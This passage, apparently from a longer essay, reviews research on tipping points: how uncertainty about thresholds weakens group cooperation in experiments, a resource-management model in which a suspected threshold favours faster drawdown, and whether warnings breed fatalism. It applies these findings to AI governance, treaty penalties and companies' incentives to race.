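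The opposite mistake is to give up on a system that people can still save. Suppose, in the same equation, that a countermeasure takes five months and can restore the condition to 0.01, and that people learn the system passed its bifurcation ten months ago. They have until 16.5 months after the bifurcation to restore the condition, so they still have a month and a half to decide. If they conclude that it is too late and do nothing, the system will collapse as they expected, which makes the mistake hard to discover.

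### Cooperating to avoid a threshold

Measuring a threshold could also help people agree to stay away from it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at a German university, who played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Every chip paid each player 5 cents, but if the group contributed too few, every player lost €15. Players could announce beforehand how much they intended to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

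When players knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups avoided it. When they knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten did. When they knew the size of the loss but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided it. Players in these last groups proposed higher targets than the others did, about 166 chips on average, but their groups then contributed about 77.

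An expensive chip costs a player 95 cents after the 5 cents it pays back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, buying one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. That covers the cost only if R is below about 15.8. With a range of 100, the chip is worth 15 cents to its buyer but €1.50 to the group, so each player would rather leave the expensive chips to the others.

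Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by varying the range.

| Threshold | What one more chip saves its buyer, on average | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total, otherwise nothing | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
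| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group had a 7% chance |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably share those groups, and they therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

In these games the range stayed the same throughout, but a real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90 per cent of what was left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and before the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that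 narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind. Even with this warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 they needed to be safe. Split equally, that was $22 per player, $2 more than an equal share of the $120 that groups typically aimed for.

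Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to stop. A better measurement makes cooperation easier, but only if the group gets it while they can still contribute enough to avoid crossing the threshold.

A deadline can be uncertain too. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game in which players didn't know when they had to reach the target. This encouraged players to return one another's generosity, but it also encouraged polarisation. Not knowing the date may therefore affect players differently from not knowing the amount.

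All these researchers had climate change in mind, but Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell the 2012 players so. The two think the results apply to other shared dangers, such as space debris and antibiotic resistance. The basic incentive probably applies to AI too. If nobody knows how much AI capability is dangerous, each company can tell itself that its next step will hardly change the risk.

The percentages don't carry over, because the dividing line depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, one more chip would be worth buying even with a range of 100. In theory, cooperation is possible under much greater uncertainty when the danger is as large as human extinction, but it isn't guaranteed, because players who expect the others to give nothing will still give nothing. Governments would also have to believe in the danger. The players knew that the loss was real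 and would hit everyone equally, and nobody could profit by crossing the threshold first. An AI company might expect to profit, and if so, knowing exactly where the threshold lies wouldn't deter it.

When a threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that countries impose on one another. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty could work similarly, for instance if its members sold advanced chips only to one another. Countries would obey the treaty's limit on training to avoid the penalty, so the limit could be exact even though nobody knows where the danger begins.

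### When a suspected tipping point favours going faster

A suspected tipping point doesn't always call for caution, even for a decision maker with no rivals. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, study a manager who draws on a resource whose reserves also fluctuate by chance. If reserves fall to a certain level, the resource permanently becomes less productive. The manager doesn't know that level but knows how likely each possible level is.

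The manager learns about the threshold only when reserves reach a new low. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80, and reserves have once fallen to 60 without harm. The threshold must then be below 60. If reserves are now at 70, the manager can safely draw them down to 61 but learns nothing by doing so. Drawing them down to 50 has a 10 in 60 chance (about 17 per cent) of tipping the resource. The best policy therefore depends on both the present level and the lowest level so far.

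Décamps and colleagues find three possibilities when reserves are at their lowest level yet:

- The manager lets reserves grow and takes only what exceeds a certain level.
- The manager takes a large amount at once and then follows the first policy.
- The manager draws reserves down as fast as possible to find out where the threshold is.

In the last case, a manager would want to keep more of the resource in reserve after it tips than before. Taking everything at once could overshoot the threshold and leave too little. The manager does better by drawing reserves down quickly but continuously, ready to stop as soon as the resource tips. Mathematically, there is no best speed, because a faster continuous drawdown always does slightly better.

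This result is a counterexample to the idea that every threshold is a reason for caution, but it is a poor guide to AI. The manager notices the tipping at once and still has a resource worth managing. With AI, the harm might appear years after the crossing, and in the worst case nobody would be left to manage anything. Décamps and colleagues cite models in which people cross a threshold without noticing and the catastrophe follows later.

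Knowing the odds is another strong assumption. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, notes that it is hard to assign any probabilities to many climate tipping points beforehand. For AI, there is even less to base them on. Past experience is also less reassuring for AI than for the manager, because a more capable model might be dangerous with the same freedom that companies safely gave a less capable one.

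### Do warnings make people give up?

Talk of thresholds could do harm even when it is accurate, if it makes people feel helpless. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) argues that people who believe the planet is a few years from a point of no return, and who can see that emissions won't fall that quickly, will reasonably conclude that nothing they do matters. It adds that a deadline of "only seven years" makes slower projects such as new nuclear power stations look pointless, when they could still cut emissions in the 2040s.

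The second complaint is stronger, and it is about people mistaking a deadline for one target for a deadline for everything. The first is a claim about psychology, but the essay offers no survey data to support it, and the results of existing studies conflict. Bellamy (2023) cites a study of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, in which climate tipping points produced a strongly fatalistic story of helplessness and collapse. Bellamy contrasts it with an online experiment on 381 people, in which descriptions of abrupt, nonlinear climate change didn't make the climate seem less controllable or more catastrophic.

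That experiment is the better test of the charge, because the researchers assigned the messages at random. Some people read that warming would be steady and saw a straight line, while others read about tipping points and saw a curve that grew steeper. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought people could achieve. Both groups were willing to donate about €7 more of a possible €50 prize to environmental groups than people who saw no message, so both versions may have encouraged action slightly.

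*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) used longer texts in a survey of 851 Norwegians. Reading about tipping points raised concern slightly more than reading about climate change in general, but both effects were very small. The survey also shows that people easily merge the two thresholds. Of the 153 people who responded when asked for an example of a tipping point, 46 mentioned that the change is hard to reverse, some using the words "point of no return", and only 18 mentioned feedback.

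These experiments count against the idea that one message about tipping points makes people give up. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated warnings, or of messages that it is already too late. Kopp and colleagues cite a British survey in which people doubted society's ability to respond to tipping points more than its ability to respond to climate change in general. This might reflect fatalism or unfamiliarity with the subject. Kopp and colleagues also argue that urgency by itself seldom produces action, because people respond best to threats that seem certain and close, and governments tend to change policy after a visible crisis. That is a reason to prepare the response in advance if the deadline for acting on a danger comes before any visible crisis.

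The reply to the charge of fatalism is that if a deadline is real, people need to know it. Hiding it to keep up their morale would leave them working on plans that can't succeed in time, and the evidence that such warnings do harm is too weak to justify hiding it. It does matter how the deadline is stated. Unlike "AI has passed the point of no return," the statement "Inspections take two years to set up, so governments that want them by the end of 2029 must agree by the end of 2027" gives governments a specific step to take and leaves other measures open if they miss the date.

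None of these surveys asked about AI, and people's opinions about AI may be less settled than those about the climate, so messages could have larger effects in either direction. A company that doesn't want governments to stop it also benefits from the belief that it can't be stopped. That is a good reason to ask any company that makes this claim which responses it has considered and why each would fail.
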